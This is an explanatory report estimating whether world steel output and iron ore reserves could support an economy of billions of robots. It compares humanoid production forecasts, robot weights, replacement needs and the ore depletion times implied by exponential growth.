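# Whether steel, iron ore and other materials could support an economy of billions of robots

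## The question and the quantities it turns on

Writers on the long-term future use "robot economy" to mean one in which machines do most of the physical work that people do now, including digging ore, pouring steel, assembling goods, putting up buildings, and building more robots. Forecasts for such an economy run to billions of machines. Each would contain steel, copper, magnets and a battery, and the mines, mills and power stations that supply them would need material too. Calculations in tonnes and years can largely answer whether the Earth holds enough material and whether industry could turn it into robots as fast as the forecasts require. This report starts with steel because the world uses more of it than of any other metal.

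### Billions of robots, and the thousands made so far

The largest forecast is Elon Musk's. In October 2024 the head of Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, told a conference in Riyadh to expect at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, at $20,000 to $25,000 each (Saba and Makary, 2024, *Elon Musk*, Reuters). Quartz quoted a softer version from the same event, that by 2040 "there will probably be more humanoid robots than there are people". Nine months earlier, Musk had agreed online with David Holz, founder of the AI company Midjourney, who expected a billion humanoids in the 2040s (Evans, 2024, *Elon Musk Backs Prediction of 1 Billion Humanoid Robots by 2040*). A forecast that grows tenfold in nine months looks more like a guess at the order of magnitude than the result of a model, and Musk has a commercial interest in selling robots. Researchers at the bank Morgan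 Stanley saw a possible 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050 (Fortune, 2025).

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on what follows once AI can automate human labour, explains how the number of robots could grow but doesn't estimate how many there would be. Once robots can do every physical task, they can build the factories that build robots, so growth in the fleet leads to further growth. A whole set of factories would multiply together, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of those machines would look nothing like a person.

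The industry that would have to grow into this is tiny. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated world output of humanoids in 2025 at about 16,000. Counts for the first half of 2026 are already higher, though they disagree:

- The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
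- Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).
- The market analysts IDC put China at more than 19,000 and at 77.9% of the world, in figures from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies about 24,500 worldwide.
- A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

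The estimates differ even more for the rest of the world. Smart Analytics Global attributes over 97% of shipments to Chinese makers, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for everyone else, while IDC's estimate of China's share leaves about 5,400. The firms may define "humanoid" differently, or one may count by maker and the other by market. For all of 2026, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 robots and Smart Analytics Global about 60,000.

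The answer also depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, and that most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. At that rate, the world would make a billion robots of all kinds every twenty years. But the forecasts are about robots that could take over a worker's job, and only thousands of those exist.

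### Stocks and flows

The forecasts mix stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at one time, such as the number of working robots at the end of 2040. A flow is an amount per year, such as the number of robots that factories ship in 2026.

| Forecast | Number of humanoids | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, in WAM | 500,000 a year | flow | 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière, if demand surges at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible | flow | end of 2030 |
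| Morgan Stanley, in Fortune | 1 billion | stock | 2050 |
| Musk, in Saba and Makary | at least 10 billion | stock | 2040 |

Suppose factories ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and no robot ever wears out. Reaching a stock of 10 billion by the end of 2040 would then require annual production to multiply by 2.3 every year, doubling about every ten months for fourteen years. In 2040 alone, factories would make about 5.8 billion robots, more than half the fleet. On the same assumptions, reaching Morgan Stanley's figure of a billion robots by 2050 would require production to grow about 44% a year, to roughly 300 million robots in the final year.

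Humanoid output has recently grown faster than either path. Denain and Rivière found that it doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, and extrapolating that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They put little trust in this extrapolation because the base is so small and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Musk's path still remains possible in the near term, since it reaches about 1.4 million robots in 2030, close to what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. If materials stop it, they will do so in the 2030s, when annual robot production becomes large relative to annual steel production.

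### Enough, fast enough, and self-copying

People who argue about billions of robots often run three questions together.

One question is whether there is enough material in the ground. Answering it means comparing the amount of iron, copper and other materials in the robot fleet and its industry with the total that miners could ever extract, regardless of how long that takes.

Can industry produce the material and parts fast enough? Answering this means comparing the rate of production with the rate required, since a world with enough ore for a trillion robots could still fail to produce a billion by a given date. The tightest limit may be a component rather than a raw material. Of the components Denain and Rivière checked, the precision gearbox was the most limiting, with current supply enough for about half a million humanoids a year.

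If robots can build mines, mills and gearbox plants as well as more robots, today's production rates are only a starting point, and the limit becomes the time the whole production chain takes to build a copy of itself.

Answering one of these does not answer the others, and each of the main sources covers only a part. Denain and Rivière study the speed of production with human engineers and managers in charge, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Forethought studies how robots build more robots, and derives its basic growth rate while "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity". Neither examines how much steel the growth would take.

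All three questions assume that robots can do human physical work, since otherwise nobody would want billions of them. Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoids, or wheeled machines with arms, become able to do most manual tasks, and Forethought supposes AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. This report takes the assumption as given, because its likelihood doesn't change the limits set by ore and furnaces.

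### What counts as ore

A mineral's resources are all the known or estimated amounts in a form that someone could some day mine. Its reserves are the part of known deposits that companies can mine at a profit with today's prices and methods. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), the yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), lists world reserves of 200 billion tonnes of crude ore, which contain 87 billion tonnes of iron. World resources exceed 900 billion tonnes of ore, which contain more than 260 billion tonnes of iron.

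The ore grade, the share of the ore that is iron, is about 44% for the reserves and 29% for the resources. The ore that mines sold in 2025 was richer, at about 62%, because miners crush and grind leaner rock and separate out the iron-bearing grains. The USGS counts output only after this step, called beneficiation, but gives reserves as crude ore, so the two can be compared directly only by the iron they contain.

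The border between reserves and resources is economic, and it moves. When the price of ore rises, rock with 25% iron may become worth crushing, which turns it from a resource into a reserve without any new discovery. Cheaper separation methods have the same effect. Tuck mentions techniques that recover hematite, one of the main iron minerals, from the waste ponds of old mines. Exploration adds new deposits, but drilling costs money, so companies have little reason to prove ore that they will not need for many decades. Mining and falling prices reduce reserves. Australia's reserves rose from 58 to 59 billion tonnes of crude ore between the 2025 and 2026 USGS editions, although its mines ship nearly a billion tonnes a year.

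Reserve figures depend on definitions as much as on geology. Australia has only 24 billion tonnes of crude ore in reserve under the code of its Joint Ore Reserves Committee or an equivalent standard, well under half the figure in the main table. Some entries are also rough. USGS (2025) gave the United States 2.3 billion tonnes of iron in 3.6 billion tonnes of crude ore, and Tuck's edition raises the iron to 2.7 billion but leaves the ore unchanged. That would make American ore 75% iron, but even pure magnetite, the richest of the common iron minerals, is only 72% iron. The entry is too small to change the world total much, but reserve figures are not precise enough to justify more than one or two significant digits.

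The Earth's crust contains more iron than is counted as resources. *#steelFacts* (2026), a booklet from the World Steel Association, the industry's trade body, ranks iron as the fourth most common element in the crust, after oxygen, silicon and aluminium. Most of it is in rock that contains too little iron to count as ore.

### From ore to steel

Iron ore contains iron bound to oxygen, mostly as hematite (Fe₂O₃) or magnetite (Fe₃O₄), and ironmaking removes the oxygen. Steelmaking uses 98% of iron ore, according to USGS's *Iron Ore Statistics and Information*.

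The older and larger route does this in a blast furnace. Workers load it with ore, limestone and coke, which is coal baked until almost only carbon remains. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, and the gas takes the oxygen from the ore:

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The pig iron that runs out of a blast furnace contains too much carbon to serve as steel. A basic oxygen furnace then blows oxygen through the melt to burn off the excess carbon, while added scrap keeps the temperature down. Worldsteel estimates that a tonne of pig iron typically takes 1.6 tonnes of ore and 450 kg of coke.

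Direct reduction makes iron without a blast furnace. Natural gas, or coal in some plants, removes the oxygen from the ore without melting it, and an electric arc furnace then melts the resulting sponge iron. The same furnace can also run entirely on scrap, so the table's figures for the electric route, all from worldsteel, average over plants with quite different inputs.

| Input per tonne of crude steel | Blast furnace and oxygen furnace | Electric arc furnace |
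|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 1,370 kg | 586 kg |
| Coal | 780 kg | 150 kg |
| Limestone | 270 kg | 88 kg |
| Scrap | 125 kg | 710 kg |

The electric furnace also uses 2.3 gigajoules of electricity per tonne, about 640 kilowatt-hours. The blast-furnace column roughly adds up, because 1,370 kg of ore at 62% iron contains about 850 kg of iron, and the scrap brings the total to 975 kg of metal for a tonne of steel.

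Scrap could replace mined ore in an economy of constant size, but it helps much less when the stock of steel is growing. The average steel product lasts 40 years, according to worldsteel, so today's scrap comes from a time when the world made far less steel (719 million tonnes in 1985). Steelmakers already recycle all the scrap collected, about 650 million tonnes a year, and they cannot remove the copper mixed in with it. Worldsteel expects scrap from worn-out products to reach 900 million tonnes a year by 2050. The renewable-energy agency IRENA is more hopeful. In *Iron and steel*, it thinks scrap could meet as much as half of steel demand by then, but it assumes demand will rise by less than a third. A robot fleet that doubled every year or two would have hardly any old robots to melt down, so nearly all the added steel would have to come from ore.

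### What the world makes now

Crude steel, the first solid form of steel after the furnace, is the usual measure of output. The world made 1,849 million tonnes of it in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Oxygen furnaces produced 69.4% of that and electric furnaces 30.3%. China made 961 million tonnes, a little over half the world total. At the input rates in the table, producing the world total takes about 1.1 billion tonnes of coal.

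Tuck estimates that mines supplied 2.6 billion tonnes of usable ore in the same year, containing 1.6 billion tonnes of iron. Australia shipped 980 million tonnes and Brazil 420 million. The ore yielded 1,271 million tonnes of pig iron and 153 million tonnes of direct reduced iron. That is 1.8 tonnes of ore for each tonne of new iron, somewhat more than the textbook 1.6. Losses, stockpiling and lean ore may explain the difference, and the higher ratio is safer for large-scale calculations.

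World steel output was 189 million tonnes in 1950 and 850 million in 2000. It peaked at 1,963 million in 2021 and has fallen slightly since. According to S&P Global, the 70 countries that report monthly, which make about 98% of the world's steel, produced 931.5 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, 0.7% less than a year earlier. Weak demand currently limits output. The OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* describes four years of shrinking demand and spare capacity at mills, and projects output of only 1,941 million tonnes in 2030, with most of the growth in India and Southeast Asia.

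## How much steel a billion robots would use

A robot cannot contain more steel than it weighs, so multiplying a robot's weight by the number of robots gives an upper bound on the steel they need. This bound is useful because manufacturers publish their robots' weights but seldom list the materials.

### The weight and make-up of one robot

Current humanoid robots weigh 50–90 kg, according to Frank Nikolic of the commodity consultancy CRU. The market-research firm Adamas Intelligence estimates that the average humanoid weighs about 60 kg in *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assumed 80 kg in his January 2025 essay *How quickly could robots scale up?*

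Manufacturers' figures vary more widely. The trade publication The Robot Report lists the R1, from the Chinese maker Unitree, at 1.2 m tall and about 25 kg, and Unitree's G1 at 35 kg. Tesla's Optimus is 1.73 m tall and weighs about 57 kg. According to Infobae's *¿Dónde hay una Coca-Cola?* (2026), composite materials and new actuators, the motor units that move the joints, have cut its weight by about 16 kg since the first prototypes. But *Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps* (2023) already gave 57 kg, so the number may be an old design target. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 90 kg for a robot 1.9 m tall that can lift 50 kg briefly and 30 kg for longer. Work in mines and steel mills would require that kind of strength, so 80 kg is a safer assumption than 60 kg.

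Steel makes up at most about half of a robot's weight, and probably a good deal less. Nikolic estimates that one robot contains 17–25 kg of aluminium, 4–8 kg of copper, 4–8 kg of battery metals and 1–2 kg of rare earths for the motor magnets. Subtracting his low figures from a 50 kg robot leaves 24 kg, and subtracting his high figures from a 90 kg robot leaves 47 kg. That remainder includes plastics and all other materials as well as steel.

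The 73 kg robot in *Surena-V* (2025) has a frame of aluminium alloy and carbon fibre under a 3D-printed plastic cover. The robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) also uses aluminium for most of its main parts, but its gearboxes and linkages are made of a hard tool steel because they have to survive heavy impacts. Robots with more joints would need more of these steel parts. Adamas Intelligence counts about 36 motors and actuators in the average humanoid so far and expects the number to approach 78, roughly the number of joints in a human body.

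All of these breakdowns are rough. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot components, partly because the industry has no standard bill of materials. Nikolic's totals are also inconsistent. For 400 million robots, he gives 10 million tonnes of aluminium (25 kg each, the top of his range) but only 1.6 million tonnes of battery metals (4 kg each, the bottom of his range). Treating the whole robot as steel avoids the need for a breakdown, but overstates the steel required by a factor of two or more.

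### A billion robots a year

At 80 kg each, a billion robots weigh 80 million tonnes. The world made 1,849 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, so building a billion all-steel robots a year would take 4.3% of it. The share falls to 3.2% at 60 kg and rises to 4.9% at the weight of Atlas. If Nikolic's breakdown is roughly right, the robots' actual steel content would be about 2% of world output or less.

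China's annual use of finished steel fell from 954 million tonnes in 2021 to 796 million in 2025, according to worldsteel. That drop is about twice the weight of a billion robots. Over the same period, India added 41.4 million tonnes a year of steelmaking capacity, according to OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, which would supply enough steel for half a billion robots a year.

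If each robot were 80 kg of steel, today's annual steel output would be enough for about 23 billion robots a year, or nearly three for every person alive. The forecasts are well below that. Adamas Intelligence calculates that reaching Musk's 10 billion robots by 2040 would require production to rise from 5 million a year in 2030 to nearly 5 billion in the last year. If production instead grew at a constant rate from 50,000 robots in 2026, it would have to reach about 5.8 billion in the last year. Those outputs would use between a fifth and a quarter of today's steel. Nikolic's own projection of 400 million robots a year in 2050 would require less than 2%.

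The 600 million tonnes of material in 10 billion robots equals a third of one year's steel output. Adamas Intelligence makes the tonnage look far more daunting by comparing it with the combined yearly output of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, which is less than 30 million tonnes. But by Nikolic's figures, copper, battery metals and rare earths make up only about a fifth of a robot's weight. Adamas Intelligence has stronger reasons to doubt the 2040 date, chiefly the supply of magnets and the speed of growth, and it describes its calculation as an illustration of the difficulty, not a forecast.

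### Replacing robots as they wear out

A fleet that has stopped growing still needs steel. If N robots each last L years, factories must replace N/L of them every year. With a mass m per robot and world steel output S, the share of steel this takes is

share = (N × m) / (L × S)

Ten billion robots that last seven years need 1.4 billion replacements a year, which weigh 114 million tonnes at 80 kg each. If the robots last three years, they need 3.3 billion replacements a year, weighing 267 million tonnes. The table gives the share of 2025 crude steel production that replacements for a steady fleet of 10 billion would use, again treating the robots as solid steel. The last row assumes that each robot weighs as much as a car.

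| Mass of one robot | 10-year life | 7-year life | 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 60 kg | 3.2% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 80 kg | 4.3% | 6.2% | 14.4% |
| 90 kg | 4.9% | 7.0% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 kg | 81% | 116% | 270% |

The lifetimes are guesses, because nobody has yet worn out a large fleet of humanoids. Nikolic assumes an average of seven years, within a range of five to ten. Todd assumes three years of work around the clock, or about 26,000 hours. That is about five times as long as a car runs if it covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. A robot that worked eight hours a day for seven years would run for about 20,000 hours, so the two estimates may differ more in hours worked per day than in total working hours. Early models could wear out sooner than either estimate. Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands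 still a problem* (2026) that Musk named durability as one reason for moving customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027.

Repairs also use steel. Todd budgets a third of a robot's price each year for maintenance, which over three years equals the price of a second robot. If spare parts contained as much steel per dollar as whole robots do, the 14% for robots that last three years would rise to 29%. Some of the maintenance money goes to labour, though, so the real increase would be smaller.

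A growing fleet needs output for two purposes, to enlarge the fleet and to replace the old robots. If the fleet grows at a steady continuous rate g and every robot lasts exactly L years, factories must make

P = gN / (1 − e^(−gL))

robots a year. As g approaches zero, this becomes N/L again. For a fleet that doubles every year, g is 0.69, and P comes to 0.70N with seven-year robots and 0.79N with three-year ones. When such a fleet passes 10 billion, factories must be turning out 7 to 8 billion robots a year, which would take 30% to 34% of today's steel at 80 kg each. The lifetime hardly matters during growth this fast, because few of the robots are old enough to fail. It matters once growth stops, when three-year robots need more than twice as much steel as seven-year ones.

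### Todd's estimate from car factories

Todd came to a billion robots a year by asking what the car industry could build if it stopped building cars. His calculation has three steps:

1. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, so the industry turns 135 million tonnes of material a year into vehicles.
2. At 80 kg per robot, the same tonnage would make 1.7 billion robots.
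3. Todd assumes a conversion efficiency of 50%, which leaves about 840 million. He rounds this to a billion a year and thinks the industry might get there in under five years.

The first two steps confirm that the amount of material is ordinary, since a billion robots would weigh less than the cars made in one year. In the third step, which is about factories, Todd assumes that a kilogram of robot takes about as much manufacturing work as a kilogram of car, with the 50% as a margin for error. His inputs are also slightly inconsistent. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a humanoid uses about 10% of the materials of a car, or 150 kg. Using that figure instead of 80 kg would cut the result to 450 million.

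Readers of the essay objected to the kilogram-for-kilogram comparison because a humanoid has many more joints than a car and has to balance, so designers must keep its weight down and pay for lighter materials. One reader suggested that robot materials might need twice as much processing per kilogram as car materials, and ten times as much for a small part of the weight. Todd agreed that a factor of two was reasonable and that he should have included it. He doubted that it would change the conclusion, because he was only estimating to an order of magnitude, and added that many robots would weigh less than 100 kg and some would not be humanoid. When readers objected that people would still want cars, he replied that converting half the car factories would still produce half a billion robots a year.

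Either correction alone leaves the order of magnitude roughly the same. Both together cut 840 million to 210 million, and a third correction of the same size would bring the result close to 100 million. However, Todd doesn't explain what the original 50% includes, so it may already cover some of the extra processing.

Factory floor space provides a check that doesn't depend on weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. For humanoids, they use the American company Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that rate, a converted car plant would make about as many robots as it once made cars, and the whole car industry would make roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

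This check is also weak because it relies on one factory's target, while RoboFab currently makes only 150–500 robots a year. A mature industry might also fit more assembly lines in each factory, because a humanoid takes up far less room than a car. Still, assembly work probably depends more on the number of parts and joints than on weight, so 80 million seems a better first guess for converted car plants than a billion. At that output, even robots made entirely of steel would use only about 0.4% of the world's steel, so a shortage of suitable factories would limit production long before a shortage of steel did.

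### Heavier machines, scrap and recycling

The small shares hold only for machines about the size of a person. A billion machines a year at 1,500 kg each would take 81% of today's annual steel output, and a robot economy would surely include some machines that heavy, such as self-driving excavators, trucks and cranes. It would need far fewer of these than humanoids, but each weighs as much as 19 humanoids. If just one robot in twenty were that heavy, the fleet would weigh almost twice as much as one made up only of humanoids.

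Humanoids could also become heavier if makers ran short of aluminium and switched to steel. Steel is nearly three times as dense, so replacing 21 kg of aluminium (the middle of Nikolic's range) with the same volume of steel would add about 40 kg. The real increase would be smaller because steel is also stiffer, so designers could make the parts thinner. Even if a 60 kg robot grew to 100 kg, the bound for a billion robots a year would rise only to 5.4%.

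Scrap makes a bigger difference. The world used 1,718 million tonnes of finished steel in 2025, about 7% less than it made as crude steel, and most of the gap is probably metal that mills trimmed off during casting and rolling. Robot factories would lose more when they cut, drilled and ground the steel they bought. If only half the finished steel ended up in the robot, which is a pessimistic assumption, each 80 kg machine would need 172 kg of crude steel. A billion robots a year would then take 9.3% of world output, and about 11 billion a year, rather than 23 billion, would use all the steel made today. Clean offcuts go back to the furnace, so this waste increases the need for furnace capacity much more than the need for ore.

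Recycling old robots likewise reduces the ore needed but leaves the shares in the table unchanged, because steelmakers have to melt the scrap again and the steel they pour counts as crude steel. If the fleet stayed the same size, as many robots would retire each year as factories built. With 90% of their steel recovered, a fleet of 10 billion robots that each last seven years would need only about 11 million tonnes of new metal a year instead of 114 million. If the fleet doubled every year, the robots retiring now would have been built seven years earlier, when output was 1/128 of its present level, so scrap would supply less than 1% of the steel for new robots.

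Recyclers would also have to take the robots apart carefully, because any copper left in the scrap would stay in the new steel. By Nikolic's figures, a humanoid contains at least a sixth as much copper as steel. Robots could do the dismantling, but designers would have to make the motors and wiring easy to remove.

### Steel outside the robots

These figures cover only the robots, not the steel in the factories that build them or in the mines, power stations and buildings where they would work. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* (Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, 2025) estimates that the world's machinery and equipment weighed about 5 billion tonnes in 2016. That is about six times as much as 10 billion robots would weigh at 80 kg each. The paper's estimates of the share of the world's metal used to make new machinery range from a quarter to a third. Giving everyone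 on Earth as much machinery as an American has would take 15 billion tonnes of metal, or nearly 2 tonnes per person.

If every robot needed that much equipment, 10 billion robots would require about 19 billion tonnes of it, more than twenty times the weight of the robots and about ten years of steel output at today's rate. This estimate is crude. Robots that work day and night could share machines in shifts, and some would take over equipment that people use now. But the estimate also omits buildings and infrastructure, which hold the largest share of the metal already in use, according to Hertwich and colleagues.

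## How far the world's iron ore would stretch

Making a billion robots would take little steel, but a large robot workforce would also use steel to construct factories, power stations, railways and buildings. The world's present stock of steel gives a rough idea of how much such an economy might need.

### The steel already in use

Wang, Ryberg and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency stagnation in global steel production urges joint supply- and demand-side mitigation*, estimated that the world had about 25 billion tonnes of steel in use in 2015, or about 3.4 tonnes per person. Buildings contained about 16 billion tonnes of it. Mills had made about 45 billion tonnes of steel products since 1900, so more than half was still in use. Eighty-three percent of the stock in use had been built after 1990.

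Nobody can weigh all the steel in a country, so researchers estimate it. They usually start from each year's steel production, subtract what factories lose as offcuts, correct for trade, and assume how long each product stays in use. The stock is the steel that has entered use and not yet left. The result depends heavily on the assumed lifetimes. In *Steel All Over the World*, Pauliuk, Wang and Müller's estimate for the United States rose 13% when they lengthened the lifetimes by a quarter and fell 18% when they shortened them by a quarter. Other researchers count buildings, cars and bridges and multiply by the steel in each. That method gave 8.8 tonnes per person for the city of New Haven in 2005, while a national estimate from production statistics gave 14.3 tonnes for 2002.

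The stock of steel in use has grown by nearly a billion tonnes a year since 2015, assuming mills supplied about 1.7 billion tonnes of finished steel a year, factories lost 15% of it and half a billion tonnes a year went out of use. That brings the stock to roughly 35 billion tonnes in 2025, or a little over 4 tonnes per person.

Rich countries have several times as much steel per person as poor ones. The first four rows of the table come from Pauliuk and colleagues, who took the two Chinese figures from earlier studies. The last row is from Watari and Fishman (2025), *Steel flows and stocks in the Global South highlight development gaps*.

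| Place | Year | Steel in use per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Germany | 2008 | 11–16 tonnes |
| South Korea, Portugal | 2008 | 6–10 tonnes |
| China | 2009 | 2.8 tonnes |
| Rural China | 2004 | 0.64 tonnes |
| 16 countries in South America, Africa and Asia | 2019 | none above about 6 tonnes |

The Chinese figures are badly out of date because China now uses more than half a tonne of finished steel per person a year. Half of the 16 countries in the last row have less than the 2–3 tonnes that Watari and Fishman take as the minimum for decent housing, transport and sanitation.

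In several of the older industrial countries, the stock of steel per person has stopped growing or nearly stopped. Pauliuk and colleagues estimate that it levels off at 13 tonnes, give or take 2. About 10 tonnes of that is in buildings and infrastructure, 1.5 in vehicles, 1.3 in machinery and 0.6 in appliances and containers. *1.5 °C pathways for the Global Industry Classification (GICS) sectors* puts buildings and infrastructure at 52% of annual steel use, mechanical equipment at 16% and road vehicles at 12%. Buildings and infrastructure hold a larger share of the stock, about three quarters, because steel stays in use longer there. A building may stand for 75 years, while a vehicle lasts about 20.

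Some of the present steel stock would be of little use to an economy that didn't run on fossil fuels. According to *Recycling fossil infrastructure for cleaner energy transitions*, oil rigs, pipelines, coal mines and fossil-fuel power stations contain about 1.34 billion tonnes of steel. That is about 4% of the 2025 stock.

Giving all 8.2 billion people 13 tonnes of steel each, the level of today's rich countries, would take 107 billion tonnes, about 72 billion more than they have now. The world's iron ore reserves contain 87 billion tonnes of iron, so making the extra steel would use most of them, even without building any extra factories for robots.

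### Where the ore is and how good it is

Australia, Brazil and Russia have nearly two thirds of the iron in the world's reserves. The table uses Tuck's figures for 2025. The last column is the iron in reserve divided by the iron mined that year.

| Country | Iron in reserves | Grade | Years at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 27 billion tonnes | 46% | 45 |
| Brazil | 15 billion tonnes | 44% | 58 |
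| Russia | 14 billion tonnes | 40% | 280 |
| India | 3.4 billion tonnes | 62% | 18 |
| China | 3.0 billion tonnes | 18% | 17 |
| World | 87 billion tonnes | 44% | 54 |

India and China will probably not stop mining in 18 years, since companies prove new reserves as they use up the old ones. The 2025 edition of the USGS summary listed reserves of 190 billion tonnes of crude ore, containing 88 billion tonnes of iron. It put resources at more than 800 billion tonnes of ore, 100 billion less than the 2026 edition did.

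Iron ores are unusually rich for metal ores. They commonly contain 30% to 65% iron, so the richest of these hold only about twice as much iron as the poorest, although China's reserves fall well below that range. The amount of equipment a mine needs, such as trucks, crushers and mills, depends mainly on how much rock it handles. A tonne of iron takes 1.6 tonnes of ore at the 62% grade that mines now sell, and 2.3 tonnes at 44%, the average grade of the reserves. If equipment grows in proportion to the rock, producing a tonne of iron from ore of that average grade would take about 1.4 times as much equipment as now.

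That is a reasonable upper limit for an industry that mines ten times as fast, as long as it is still mining the reserves. The true increase might be smaller, because many mines already dig lower-grade rock and enrich it before they sell it. Furnaces would be little affected, since they would still receive ore enriched to about the same grade. But at 29% iron, the average for all identified resources, a tonne of iron takes more than twice as much rock as at 62%, and at the Chinese average it takes three and a half times as much. Lower-grade ore often also needs finer grinding, which adds to the cost.

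Iron ore is so rich and abundant that geology places almost no constraint on iron at today's rate of mining. Without any new discovery, the reserves would last 54 years and the identified resources about 160.

### How many doublings the ore allows

A robot economy would not mine at today's rate. Suppose mines produce F tonnes of iron a year at the start and the rate doubles every T years. After n doublings, the total they have mined is

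total = F × T × (2ⁿ − 1) / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. F is now about 1.6 billion tonnes. With a doubling time of one year, five doublings use 72 billion tonnes and a sixth would take the total to 145 billion, so the reserves run out early in the sixth year. The identified resources run out before the end of the seventh.

| Doubling time | Reserves last | Identified resources last |
|---|---|---|
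| 1 year | 5.3 years (5.3 doublings) | 6.8 years (6.8 doublings) |
| 2 years | 8.6 years (4.3 doublings) | 11.7 years (5.8 doublings) |
| 5 years | 15 years (3.1 doublings) | 23 years (4.6 doublings) |
| 21 years | 31 years (1.5 doublings) | 56 years (2.7 doublings) |

The last row is for growth of 3.4% a year, the average for steel production between 1900 and 2015 in the study by Wang and colleagues. Even this ordinary industrial growth, if it resumed and never slowed, would use up all currently identified ore within a lifetime. Slower growth allows fewer doublings before the ore runs out, because miners spend longer at each level of output and so use more ore there.

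Better geological data would change these dates very little. If the identified resources were twice as large as the USGS estimates, they would last for one more doubling. The revision from 800 to 900 billion tonnes of ore added 38 years of mining at the present rate, but it would give an industry that doubled every year only two more months. If a fifth of the iron stayed behind in mine waste and slag, the growth would end only about four months sooner.

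An industry that doubled every year would be mining more than a hundred times as much iron as today by the time the identified resources ran out. Construction of mines and mills might well fall behind that pace long before the ore ran out.

### A tenfold economy and a larger one

Whether there is enough ore for an economy ten times as large depends on what grows tenfold. If annual iron production grows tenfold, doubling every year, mines extract 21 billion tonnes of iron during that growth, about a quarter of the reserves. If production doubles every two years, they extract 42 billion tonnes, about half the reserves. If it doubles every five years, they extract 104 billion tonnes, which is more than the reserves but only 40% of the resources.

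The first tenfold increase in the world's steel stock, from 35 to 350 billion tonnes, would require 315 billion tonnes of additional steel, but identified ore resources contain only a little over 260 billion tonnes of iron. A tenfold increase from the 2015 stock of 25 billion tonnes would have required 225 billion tonnes, which is most of the iron in those resources.

A robot economy would not have to copy the whole stock, though. Most of the steel is in buildings and infrastructure, including many homes, offices and roads for people. Machinery and vehicles make up about a fifth of the stock in the countries that Pauliuk and colleagues studied. If that share holds worldwide, they contain about 7 billion tonnes of steel, and increasing their number tenfold would take another 66 billion. The reserves could supply that, with enough left for many new factory buildings, so a shortage of ore is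 unlikely to prevent the first tenfold increase in machinery and vehicles.

The ore limits how large a steel-based economy could eventually become. If miners extracted all the identified iron and lost none of it, the stock would reach about 295 billion tonnes, roughly eight times the present one. For 8.2 billion people that is 36 tonnes each, nearly three times the level at which rich countries have stopped adding steel. That would be enough for most ideas of a very wealthy world, but not for output that kept doubling every year for decades.

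Some scenarios without robots come close to the same range. IAMC, a consortium of climate and energy modellers, has published projections in which the total stock of materials grows from 2020 to 2100 by 55% in the slowest scenario and ninefold in the fastest. Most of that weight is presumably sand, gravel and concrete, but if steel grew as fast as the total, the fastest scenario too would need roughly all the iron ore now identified.

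### Iron from common rock

Average rock could still supply iron after the identified ore ran out, because the Earth's crust is about 5% iron by weight. Quarrying 1% of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia, to a depth of 100 metres would bring up about 400,000 billion tonnes of rock. That rock would contain 20,000 billion tonnes of iron, almost 80 times the identified resources. At one doubling a year, this would add only about six years of growth.

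The move to poorer rock could be gradual. In the 1970s the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper are either concentrated in ore minerals or scattered as single atoms through ordinary rock, with little in between. Miners who exhaust the ore minerals face a sudden jump in cost. Skinner expected no such gap for iron and aluminium because they are so common. There should be more rock at each lower grade, so miners could work down from 30% iron towards 5% in small steps.

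The cost would still rise, mainly because of the energy needed, and the increase would depend on which minerals contain the iron. Some common rocks contain grains of magnetite, which magnets can pull out once the rock is ground. Grinding takes perhaps 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, or about 300 kilowatt-hours (1 gigajoule) per tonne of iron if all the iron is in magnetite grains. The coal now used to make a tonne of blast-furnace steel contains roughly 20 gigajoules.

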